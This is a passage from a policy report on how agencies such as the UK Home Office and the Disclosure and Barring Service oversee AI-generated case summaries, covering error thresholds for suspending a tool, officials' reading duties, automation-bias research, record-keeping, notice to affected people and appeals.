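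A change to the prompt, search settings or document-reading software needs the same test. Developers should not see all the test files, because they will tend to adjust the prompt until it works on the ones they know. The agency can hold some back and add recent cases before each test.

### When to suspend the tool

Neither the pilot evaluation nor the ministers' answers give a failure rate at which the Home Office would stop using its tool. Open Rights Group wants the tool suspended now. Without a limit fixed in advance, the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether 22% is too high. A manager with a backlog also has a strong reason to tolerate a bad result once staff depend on the tool.

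Suppose an agency will accept a critical omission in 1% of summaries. In a monthly sample of 100, it should expect one. If it suspended the tool whenever reviewers found two, it would often stop a tool performing as planned. If it waits for four, it will suspend a tool with a true rate of 1% in only about 2% of months. If the true rate rises to 5%, the agency has about a 74% chance of suspending the tool in any one month. At 3%, the chance is only 35%, so the agency should also add up the results over several months.

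| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Two or three critical omissions in a monthly sample of 100 | Look for a common cause and double the next sample |
| Four or more | Suspend the tool and check recent cases |
| One wrongful closure that left somebody in danger | Stop closing cases of that type until someone has found the cause |
| Any fault that affects a whole class of files, such as unread handwriting | Suspend the tool for that class at once and reopen closed cases |
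| A new model or prompt that has not passed the test | Do not use it on live cases |

The third and fourth rules do not depend on a rate, because one case may be enough to reveal a fault in the software. If the tool skipped the handwritten letter about Mr Price, the swimming coach, it has probably skipped every other handwritten letter. Waiting for three more examples would leave more children at risk.

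The named owner of the tool should have the power to suspend it without first asking the people who promised the savings. Staff must also be able to handle cases without it. In the pilot, cases with a rejected summary went through in the usual way, which was easy because there were only a few. An agency that has cut its staff to match the time saved may have too few people left to switch the tool off.

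## What the deciding official must read and do

An agency can use monitoring to learn how often its summaries leave something out, but monitoring covers only a sample of cases. In the rest, the deciding official is usually the last person who could notice a missing fact before the decision takes effect, and she has to open the file to do so. The summary saves her little time if she reads the whole file, but if she doesn't, she depends on text that nobody has checked. Agencies tend to promise both that summaries will save time and that officials will read the file, and much of the argument over the British asylum tool is about whether both are possible.

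### Where the 23 minutes came from

In the asylum pilot, decision-makers with a summary took 23 minutes less to review interview transcripts than those without one. Users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and "orientated them to the basis of claim". On this account, caseworkers read the same pages faster because they already know what the claim is about. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers are "required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding, and that quality assurance includes checking whether staff considered every document submitted in support of a claim.

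Critics think officials saved time by reading less of the evidence. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion the group commissioned, argues that if officials must check each summary against the whole transcript, it is "difficult to conceive how any efficiencies would be realised". The lawyers suspected that caseworkers rely materially on the summaries, since otherwise the tool would have little purpose. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that checking AI output can create work, citing a caseworker who complained that the department's policy search tool had not provided references.

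The pilot's figures are compatible with both accounts. A review with the tool took 49 minutes, which is enough time to read 50 pages of questions and answers at about a page a minute. A summary may also make the material easier to absorb. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites earlier research in which people recalled more from summarised texts than from full ones. But a caseworker who skimmed would also finish early, and participants in the pilot logged their own cases.

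Caseworkers may also have saved time on notes and rereading. The Home Office says the tool is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation", which suggests that some users had seen the case before. If an official used to read a transcript, make notes and reread it before writing her decision, the summary could replace the notes, and she would still read the transcript once. Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, described roughly this saving. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that she told the radio station LBC the tool could cut the time spent summarising each case by almost a third. That saving would be less worrying, although writing their own notes makes officials work out what matters.

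The Home Office could narrow the dispute by recording which transcript pages officials open, and for how long, in cases with and without a summary. Similarly, the legal opinion recommends technical measures that make decision-makers view the source material, and an audit trail of each step. A log of page views can't prove that officials paid attention, but if it showed that they never went past page ten in half the transcripts, it would be hard to maintain that the summary only orients them.

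Open Rights Group also objects that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the original. This is consistent with Norris, because reading a transcript to decide a claim is a different task from checking a summary against it. An official who reads the transcript with an open mind may not need to check the summary. An official who starts with the summary and then looks through the transcript for confirmation follows the rule but may miss a second arrest that the summary left out.

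### Experiments with scores and recommendations

Most research on human oversight concerns software that gives an official a score, a match or a recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and asked whether people can do what the policies require. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine. Others required officials to keep their discretion, or called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

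Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence was against these policies. That evidence included many studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This is discouraging for the Disclosure and Barring Service, which lists training, guidance and mandatory review among its remedies for over-reliance.

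People also reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Later research on public officials explored *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used the term in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, cites that article among several studies as evidence of this pattern.

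Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

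One group of 460 chose without help. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who chose alone had tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Biased advice can evidently change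 the overall pattern of decisions even when people often ignore it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An experiment at the University of Washington seems to point the other way. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives the main result in its title. But the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. An agency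 cannot apply a rate of automation bias from either study to its own staff.

### Why a summary is harder to oversee

An official can see that a recommendation is advice and disagree with it, and the agency can count how often she does. A summary without a recommendation gives her no verdict to override, and it may omit information that would lead her to a different decision. The European professionals could see each applicant's details beside the AI's grade. But an official deciding the case of Ms Hale, the care worker, could distrust AI, weigh every sentence of the summary carefully and still ban her because it left out the rota.

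In one respect, an official's distrust is more useful with an AI summary than with a risk score. She can check the summary against the file, but she often has only her own hunch to replace a score.

Some of the older evidence does apply to summaries. Green describes simulated cases in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to weigh risk more heavily than other considerations. People respond to the factors an algorithm highlights, often without realising it. A summary highlights some facts by including them and putting them first, so it could have a similar effect even if it recommends nothing.

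Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested summaries directly, although with shoppers. They asked 278 people in the United States to rate a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags on five-point scales. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after seeing an AI summary, and again after seeing four customer reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. Each summary had a favourable and an unfavourable version, so the one shown sometimes contradicted the reviews.

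The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 of a point when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the summary came first, unfavourable ones moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and favourable ones by about 0.3. The difference may be partly because a seller's description leaves little room for opinions to improve, but it is still a reason for caution when a summary contains an allegation.

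Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summary's influence. This makes it less reassuring that nobody interviewed in the asylum pilot thought the summary had affected their decisions.

The experiment also offers some support for the Home Office. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary, so reading the original can correct a misleading first impression. But these participants had only four short reviews, and the conflict was obvious. An official searching 400 emails for one sentence that the summary left out has a much harder task. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which enforcement officials decide realistic cases from flawed summaries, with and without the file.

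### File first or summary first

These results favour reading the file before the summary when the file is short enough. Ms Hale's official would see the rota before she had made up her mind, and could then use the summary to check her memory. But she would lose the orientation that asylum caseworkers valued, and nearly all the time saving. Staff may also gradually go back to reading the summary first, because it is shorter and already on the screen.

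An agency could help officials find the relevant evidence without rewriting the applicant's account. The legal opinion for Open Rights Group suggests a tool that labels the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. The official would know where to look but would still read the applicant's own words. Because the labels could miss a paragraph, the official would still need to read the whole transcript.

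The agency can also require the official to write down a preliminary view before opening the AI summary. Green cites experiments in which results improved when people were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. The note should briefly state what the official would do now and identify the page that best supports that decision and the page that most weakens it. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation wants reviewers to be able to defend a decision independently of the AI's suggestion, and such a note is good evidence that they can.

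Writing down their own view before opening the AI summary might take officials five minutes a case, or 100 hours a month across 1,200 cases. The note can easily become a formality. Software that unlocks the summary once someone types a note will also accept "concerns noted, see file". A supervisor can look for identical notes, and for officials whose view never changes after they open the summary or always changes to match it.

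### Full reading and second readers

Many agencies will not have time to read every file in full. A common-sense compromise is to require the official to read the whole file before any adverse decision and to check a sample of the other files. This focuses effort on decisions that would harm someone, where courts are also most likely to ask what the official considered. The official needs to read the person's representations in full in every case.

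The weakness of this rule is that the summary helps determine which files it covers. If a summary makes an assault look like a training matter, nobody proposes an adverse decision, so nobody reads the file. The agency could also select files for full reading based on facts in the original referral form, such as any mention of an injury, a child or a weapon. Otherwise, staff who are short of time may learn to close cases to avoid reading the files.

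Even an adverse decision cannot depend on one person reading every page of a 5,000-page file. A sensible minimum is for the official to read the representations, the original documents on every disputed point, everything the software failed to process, and a random selection of documents that the summary does not cite. If she finds a critical fact in that selection, she should stop relying on the summary and have someone search the rest of the file.

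A second reader who never sees the summary gives better protection, because the summary's framing cannot mislead both people. If they reach different conclusions, the agency knows to review the file again. The agency has to pay for an extra full reading, so it will probably have to reserve this for bans and other serious penalties. The second reader should not see the first official's conclusion either. When second readers see that conclusion, or when two colleagues regularly check each other's work, they soon start agreeing out of politeness.

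For a decision like Ms Hale's, where the official can read the whole file in ten minutes, a workable routine would be:

1. Read every document, including photographs and attachments, before opening the summary.
2. Write down a provisional view, with the best evidence for and against it.
3. Read the summary. Look up anything in it that seems new, and note anything important that it left out.
4. Report an omission or a misleading sentence, even if it did not affect this case.
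5. Write the reasons from the original documents, without copying the summary.

### Testing reviewers and giving them room to disagree

An agency that relies on its officials to catch omissions should find out how many they catch. Staff can test this by removing a critical fact from the summary of a finished case and putting the case into an official's queue as if it were new. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The Ministry for Regulation recommends periodic reviews of how people engage with AI, and such a review could include a count of the planted omissions that officials caught.

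Testing officials with planted errors takes staff time, and someone has to make sure that a false case never leads to a real letter. Officials may also resent being tricked, so the agency should tell them that it runs these tests and use the results to change the work rather than to discipline individuals. The tests lose their value if staff learn to recognise the files, or if managers plant wrong dates because officials catch those more often than a missing rota.

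Officials also need protected reading time, which means managers set caseloads by how long the reading takes. The legal opinion warned that "time-stressed" decision-makers could come to rely on summaries by default. Officials with protected time will make fewer decisions a month unless the agency hires more people, and managers are likely to treat that time as spare capacity when a backlog grows. A fixed minimum reading time can also fail if officials leave the file open for 30 minutes while they do something else.

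Finally, an official must be able to reject a summary and work from the file without asking permission. This adds little work if rejections are rare, and the reasons for them help the agency find faults. But officials may not use a formal power to reject. Gaudeul and colleagues report that, in interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If rejecting a summary means filling in a long form and missing a target, most officials will accept the summary. The asylum tool's inbox, which received seven reports in four months, may be an example.

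### How many omissions get through

To estimate what a reading rule can achieve, suppose an agency has 1,200 cases a month and 16 caseworkers, as in the barring trial, and 3% of its summaries leave out a critical fact. Suppose also that officials read 40% of the files in full and catch 80% of the omissions in those files. These percentages are assumptions and do not describe the barring service, which requires its caseworkers to review the evidence in every case.

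Undetected omissions = cases × omission rate × (1 − share of files read × share of omissions caught)

= 1,200 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 24.5

Of 36 summaries with a critical omission, officials would catch between 11 and 12 and miss about 24. Most of those they miss, about 22, would be in files that nobody reads.

Suppose a full reading takes 72 minutes, as it did without the tool in the asylum pilot, and reading a summary takes five. The first row of the table is for an agency that reads only the summaries.

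| Files read in full | Omissions caught in those files | Undetected, out of 36 | Reading hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 36 | 100 |
| 40% | 80% | 24 | 676 |
| 40% | 30% | 32 | 676 |
| 70% | 80% | 16 | 1,108 |
| 100% | 80% | 7 | 1,540 |
| 100% | 30% | 25 | 1,540 |

The 30% in the table is closer to what physicians achieved with AI-drafted messages in the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. If officials do no better, they will miss about as many omissions by reading every file as they would by carefully reading 40% of them. Requiring officials to read every file therefore achieves little if they skim.

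Without the tool, reading every file would take 1,440 hours, or 90 hours a month for each caseworker. Reading a summary as well as every file at the old speed would take longer. If summaries reduced each review to 49 minutes, as in the asylum pilot, the total would fall to 980 hours. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the catch rate. About seven omissions would go undetected if the rate stayed at 80%, and about 14 if faster reading lowered it to 60%.

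The number of missed omissions also depends on the omission rate. Under the original assumptions, at a 1% rate the agency would have 12 omissions a month and miss about eight. At 5%, it would have 60 and miss 41.

The sum also assumes that officials are equally likely to read any file, but they will probably read more of the ones that look serious. Suppose half of all files look minor, and officials read 20% of those and 60% of the rest. If the omissions are evenly divided between the two groups, about 24 still go undetected, but 15 of them are now in files that look minor. Some of those files may contain the abuse that the summary left out.

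At the original rates, an official must read files for about 50 hours to catch one critical omission, because each file takes 1.2 hours and only 2.4% of readings catch one. An agency can reasonably decide that this is too much time to prevent a mistaken warning letter. That decision would be harder to defend when the mistake could be a ban that ends a career or a closed case that leaves a child with an abuser. Managers should make the choice openly when they set caseloads, because otherwise each official makes it alone whenever she decides whether to open a file.

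### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

Green goes further and argues that human oversight policies give a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a poor tool and point to the person who checks its output. He says officials who do not trust a tool without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it. The policies also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

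Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool itself. The agency would have to show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it effectively. Before adopting the tool, it would test how well people and the algorithm work together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

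Enforcement decisions usually require much discretion. For such decisions, Green would exclude an untrustworthy algorithm and allow a trustworthy one only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit. To meet this test, an agency would have to give its own caseworkers some flawed summaries before launch and measure how many omissions they caught. The asylum pilot did not measure this, because specialists had already removed the flawed summaries.

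Defenders of human review can reply that it works when agencies organise it properly. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect and abuse, overrode many of its errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he says it is an open question by how much. He is pessimistic partly because agencies adopt predictive algorithms that outperform people, for that very reason, and then ask the same people to judge when the predictions are wrong. This problem applies less to summaries, because an official can easily compare a summary with a five-document file if she has the documents and the time.

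*Better Together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, defends oversight on grounds of accountability and empathy as well as the correction of bias. Someone facing a ban may reasonably want a person to consider his explanation, even if that person is no better than software at spotting errors. This supports having an official read the explanation itself, but gives little support for having the official read only an AI summary of it.

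Public approval would also have drawbacks. A small licensing council could spend months on a tool that only sorts complaints, and no elected body could sensibly vote on every change to a prompt. Green would apply his process only above a threshold of seriousness. An agency could seek approval for the tool's use, tests and error limits, and let its technical staff handle later versions that pass the same tests.

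Green is right that the agency should have to prove that human review works when properly resourced. It can test this by planting omissions in the summaries and reporting the share its officials catch, along with its caseload and its rule on what they must read. If officials miss most of the omissions, or if the agency cannot provide the staff hours needed to catch them, it should not present their review as the safeguard that makes the tool acceptable.

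## Telling the person affected and correcting mistakes

Even a careful official with enough time will miss some omissions that the person under investigation would spot at once. Ms Hale, the care worker accused of hurting a resident, would notice that a summary of her file left out the staff rota. But she can point this out before the decision only if the agency shows her the summary or the evidence behind it. If she discovers the omission after she has been banned, she will need records of what the official saw.

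### What to keep for each case

A court or tribunal could learn something different from each record the agency keeps:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The summary exactly as the official saw it | Whether it contained the disputed fact |
| Version number of the model, prompt and settings | Which other cases may have the same fault |
| Documents supplied to the tool, and the passages that reached the model | Whether the document reader, the search or the model lost the fact |
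| Pages the official opened | Whether she could have found the fact herself |
| Her corrections to the summary | Whether she checked it, and which faults she found |
| Her reasons, with page references to the case file | Whether the evidence supports her findings |

Suppose Ms Hale challenges her ban. The records show that the software received a photograph of the rota but extracted no text, and that the official never opened the photograph. A judge can work out what went wrong without asking the official what she was thinking. The same records could protect the agency. If they show that the official opened the photograph, and she explained in her reasons that sign-in records showed a swapped shift, the rota's omission from the summary made no difference.

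When an official corrects a summary, the agency should store the corrected version beside the original. Overwriting the original would destroy the evidence of the tool's mistake and make the tool look more accurate in later checks.

The official's reasons should refer to the case file, not the summary. "Three witnesses support the allegation" could come straight from a summary. A better sentence would be "Mr Field named Ms Hale to a colleague the next morning (colleague's statement, page 2), but the rota lists her as off duty." To write it, the official has to know who said what, and she then has to explain which evidence she preferred. She could still copy page references from a summary with citations without reading the pages, so a supervisor can compare a sample of the references with the record of pages opened.

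The agency should keep these records for at least as long as someone can challenge the decision. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but many appeals would need them for much longer. The agency should also keep records of closed complaints for a long time, because a second complaint years later may be the first sign that closing the original was a mistake. The records will contain details of health and abuse, so the agency should restrict access and set a deletion date.

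### Whether the summary is an internal document

An agency may argue that a summary is a working paper, like an official's handwritten notes, and that nobody outside the agency is entitled to see it. American law gives this argument some support. In *Montrose Chemical Corporation v. Train* (1974), a manufacturer of the pesticide DDT asked for summaries that staff had written for the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, condensing more than 9,000 pages of evidence from a hearing on whether to ban DDT. A federal appeals court let the agency withhold them under the freedom of information law. Staff had used judgement in choosing what to include, and the court thought that releasing their choices would expose how the head of the agency had reached his decision.

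An enforcement agency has a weaker case for withholding an AI summary. The evidence about DDT was already public, so the manufacturer could check the decision against it, whereas Ms Hale may not have her whole file. Courts also protect internal advice partly because staff may be less frank if outsiders will read it, but a model will not write more cautiously if Ms Hale might see the result. The agency could still reply that a summary reveals what its investigators look for, which is a reasonable concern in a fraud case.

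British judges have been more willing to look at the original documents. In *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), a member of an Orange lodge challenged restrictions on a parade. In a sworn statement, the commission had described reports from the police and others but had not produced them. Lord Bingham wrote that an authority should ordinarily produce a document that was significant to its decision, because "any summary, however conscientiously and skilfully made, may distort". The House of Lords ordered the commission to give the reports to the judge first, so that he could decide whether any confidential parts should stay hidden.

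If an official relied on an AI summary, the summary and the original evidence are both documents that were significant to the decision. It therefore seems right to treat a summary as part of the case record if an official read it before deciding. An agency can reasonably keep discarded drafts and test runs internal.

Individuals in Britain can also ask an agency for the personal data it holds about them, including data in a summary. Agencies can refuse to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice certain regulatory work, and they must consider other people mentioned in the file. DBS, for example, may hold data on the person who made a referral and on witnesses and victims. A summary of Ms Hale's case also contains information about Mr Field and his daughter.

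### A public register

An agency can tell the public that it uses a tool without contacting anyone individually. Paragraph 5 of the ACUS recommendation asks agencies to list on their websites the algorithmic tools they "meaningfully use" to investigate, inspect, audit or gather evidence. It also asks them to describe the sources and nature of the data these tools use.

Britain has a central register for this purpose, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy has required departments to use it since 2024, and later extended the requirement to many other central bodies, but no statute imposes a fine for leaving a tool out. The requirement generally covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives the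 example of software that turns images into text. A department that uses such software to archive handwritten documents need not register it, but may need to if the software digitises application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect their chances. On that reasoning, a tool that might skip a handwritten letter in a barring case belongs on the register.

DBS has registered its tool, and Illingworth says the courts service, the prosecution service and Ofsted have registered theirs. The Home Office has not registered either of its asylum tools. It says development began before the register became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Other departments have been slow too. According to a case document from the data protection regulator, the ICO, the Department for Work and Pensions refused in February 2025 to release a list of the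 AI tools it planned to register, because it intended to publish the information later.

A register entry costs little to produce, does not endanger informants, and gives journalists and researchers something to examine. Illingworth learned of the barring tool from its entry. But few people facing a ban will search a government register, and those who do cannot learn from an entry what the summary of their own case contained.

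### A line in the decision letter

Under paragraph 4 of the ACUS recommendation, when an agency tells a regulated person about an action it has taken during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should specify whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis for taking that action". The recommendation is not binding, and existing legal requirements take precedence over it.

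An agency could avoid giving notice by arguing that its official relied on the file and used the summary only for orientation. A simpler rule would be to mention the tool whenever an official saw its output before deciding. The letter could state: "We used an AI tool to summarise the referral. The official then read the documents listed below. You can ask us for a copy of the summary." The list of documents matters most, because Ms Hale could see immediately whether it included the rota.

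American agencies once had a firmer duty to notify the people affected. The Biden administration's memorandum on federal AI listed notice among the safeguards for tools that affect people's rights, but the safeguards in its replacement do not include individual notice.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require a body to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The body must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Both duties depend on the high-risk classification, which takes effect for listed systems in December 2027. The mortgage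 broker's regulator would probably have neither duty, because fining brokers is not on the list.

A line in the decision letter reaches Ms Hale after the official has made the decision, so she can correct a mistake only by asking for a review or appealing. People may also stop noticing the line if every letter includes the same one.

### Sending the summary for correction

An agency can avoid that delay by sending the summary with the notice of its proposed decision. Asylum applicants already have part of this protection. Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary. An applicant who described two arrests would notice if the summary mentioned only one.

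However, people notice some kinds of omission more easily than others, and they have little reason to report one that helps them. Mr Price, the swimming coach, would benefit if the summary left out the letter about his previous club. The parents who complained about him would want the letter included, but they may not know it exists. Sending the summary to the person under investigation therefore protects mainly against wrongful action, and the agency still needs its own checks for omissions that make a case look weaker.

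A summary can also endanger an informant even if it contains no names. An accused person who reads that a colleague saw an incident during a night shift may know who was working. Someone who understands the workplace should therefore check for such clues. The agency should redact a copy of the stored summary instead of asking the model for a safer one, because a second summary may contain different facts. It should also mark each redaction so that the recipient does not mistake it for an omission.

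Sending a summary during a live investigation could let a suspect destroy records or warn others, so the agency has good reason to wait until it proposes a decision. By then it usually has to disclose its case anyway, so this risk is a poor reason never to send the summary. When DBS proposes to bar someone, it already sends them the material it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond. Adding a redacted summary should reveal little more and cause almost no delay. Where officials must act at once to protect someone, they can send the summary afterwards.

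Letting people correct summaries may take more time in asylum cases. If summaries save 23 minutes each, as in the Home Office pilot, 1,000 of them save about 383 hours. If a fifth of applicants send corrections and an official needs 20 minutes to deal with each, that takes about 67 hours, or 17% of the saving. But if every applicant also needs half an hour with an interpreter, the interpreting alone would take 500 hours. An agency could reduce this by adding the summary to the existing check of the interview record, so that one interpreter helps with both.

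The agency should place any corrections beside the summary in the person's own words. Having the model rewrite the summary to include them could distort them. A correction may also contain a new claim that nobody has checked, which an official then has to compare with the file.

Paragraph 7 of the ACUS recommendation complements these forms of notice. Under it, agencies should give people effective ways to raise concerns or complaints about a tool or its results, so that the agency can respond or take corrective action. Unlike paragraph 4, it is not limited to regulated persons, so a complainant could use such a process too, though it would help her only if she knew that the agency had used a tool.

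### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

The fullest legal argument for telling people about AI summaries comes from the opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned on the two Home Office asylum tools. Robin Allen and Dee Masters of Cloisters Chambers and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers signed it on 22 February 2026, and the group published it in March. The barristers were advising the group, which campaigns against these tools. They worked from public information, before the summary tool went live for all caseworkers.

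The barristers argue that, as a matter of fairness, applicants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their claim, to know how it is being used, and to receive the summary. They reason that a wrong decision could return an applicant to torture, that the summary condenses sensitive information the applicant supplied, and that the applicant is well placed to correct it. They say that failing to tell applicants "is likely to be unlawful".

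One of the cases they cite is *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). A public body had used a computer model to assess whether an Alzheimer's drug was worth its cost, and had given the manufacturer a version it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, so that the manufacturer could test the results. The comparison helps applicants but is not exact, because the body had based its conclusions on the model's figures, whereas the Home Office insists that its caseworkers base their decisions on the transcript.

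The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" under the rule on relevant evidence if the official properly considers all the source material. They found no sign that officials were letting the tools make their decisions, but were concerned that the Home Office had too few safeguards to make sure officials read everything. They warn that officials who rely on flawed summaries instead may overlook relevant evidence or base decisions on serious factual mistakes. They also say the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the alternatives.

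The summaries contain personal data, often about religion, politics or sexuality. British data protection law requires such data to be accurate and its use transparent, and generally gives people the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. The barristers think the Home Office would break these rules by producing inaccurate summaries, by not explaining that it uses the tool, or by refusing applicants access. An exemption for immigration control applies only where exercising these rights would be likely to harm that control, and the barristers could not foresee how it would.

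The argument about access seems stronger than the one about inaccuracy. The law on accuracy requires reasonable steps to erase or correct wrong data, so a single mistake does not by itself prove that the Home Office broke it. The right to correction also lets people have incomplete data completed, taking into account why the agency holds it. An applicant could use this right to challenge an omission, but only if he knew something had been left out.

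Public bodies must consider how their policies may affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The Home Office assessed the tools' impact on equality for the pilot but refused to publish the assessment. The barristers therefore said they could not be satisfied that it had met this duty. They also noted that equality law has exceptions for immigration. The refusal to publish does not establish a breach, since a department can assess the impact properly without publishing the result.

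Open Rights Group's headline about the opinion, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, was firmer than Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, which described a "significant risk". The opinion uses both phrases. It calls the failure to inform applicants likely to be unlawful, and mostly refers to risk when discussing how officials might use the summaries.

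The government maintains that applicants need no special notice because a person makes the decision. In a freedom of information reply quoted in the opinion, the Home Office called the summary an additional aid that does not replace the need to review the full transcript. Norris told Parliament the same in April. In August his successor, Turley, confirmed that applicants "are not specifically told" about AI. According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson later said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

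The department has moved slowly on openness more generally. Norris wrote on 13 April that it had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessments, and by October it had released them only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group. The government's AI Playbook tells departments to be open about their use of AI. In June, Open Rights Group reported that the Home Office, in a reply that referred to the pilots, had confirmed it did not follow the playbook's principles.

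No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. A judge might well accept the Home Office's answer if the department could prove that caseworkers read every transcript in full. But a summary can influence how someone reads the original. Applicants can also correct the summary at little risk to anyone else, since it summarises their own words. The case for showing it to applicants is therefore stronger than for most enforcement summaries, whatever a court decides about the existing law.

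### What barring appeals can correct

Appeals against DBS bans show how a tribunal can correct an official who missed evidence. In the cases described here, people made the decisions from files without AI, but the same legal tests would apply to a decision based on an AI summary.

A barred person in England or Wales can ask the Upper Tribunal for permission to appeal on the ground that DBS made a mistake of law or a mistake in a finding of fact on which it based the decision. In *PF v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2020), the tribunal held that a factual mistake can be an incorrect finding, an incomplete finding or an omission. If DBS had overlooked Ms Hale's rota, she could argue that its finding about the evening of 4 March was incomplete. If DBS had considered the rota but not explained why it still thought she was there, she could argue that its reasons were inadequate, which is a mistake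 of law.

In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS)* (2025), Judge Butler of the Upper Tribunal found that the barring decision rested on errors of fact and contained material errors of law, so she sent the case back to DBS for a fresh decision. When the tribunal sends a case back, it can set out facts that DBS must accept, which prevents the agency from repeating the same error. DBS must usually take the person off the list until it decides again. In other cases, the tribunal can order DBS to remove the person permanently.

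The tribunal cannot simply substitute its own view. By statute, whether barring someone is appropriate is not a question of law or fact. The Court of Appeal held in *Disclosure and Barring Service v JHB* (2023) that a tribunal does not show a factual mistake merely by weighing the same papers differently. In *Disclosure and Barring Service v RI* (2024), it confirmed that the tribunal may hear evidence from the barred person and assess it against the documents. Ms Hale could therefore explain in person where she was that night.

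Such an appeal can succeed without anyone mentioning AI, because the tribunal compares the findings with the evidence. But Ms Hale's lawyers could use records of the summary to find where the mistake began, and DBS could use them to identify other people it might have barred for the same reason. Appeals also take time, and a barred care worker may have lost her career long before a tribunal corrects the mistake. AA's case number dates from 2023, and Judge Butler gave her decision in July 2025.

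### Complainants whose cases an agency closes

Mr Field has no equivalent appeal if DBS closes the referral about Ms Hale, because only a barred person has that right. If an official wrongly concludes from a summary that there is no evidence of harm or a risk of harm, DBS never sends a proposed decision, and nobody makes representations. The home made the referral, so Mr Field may not know that DBS had a case.

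Many enforcement systems make it easier to contest a decision to enforce than a decision not to. An adverse decision takes something from an identifiable person, so legislatures give that person a right to contest it. Agencies also need freedom to decide which cases to assign their limited staff to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the US Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections that it had approved only for medical uses. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. In Britain, a complainant can sometimes seek judicial review, but she must act quickly, pay for lawyers and show a legal error in a decision she may know very little about.

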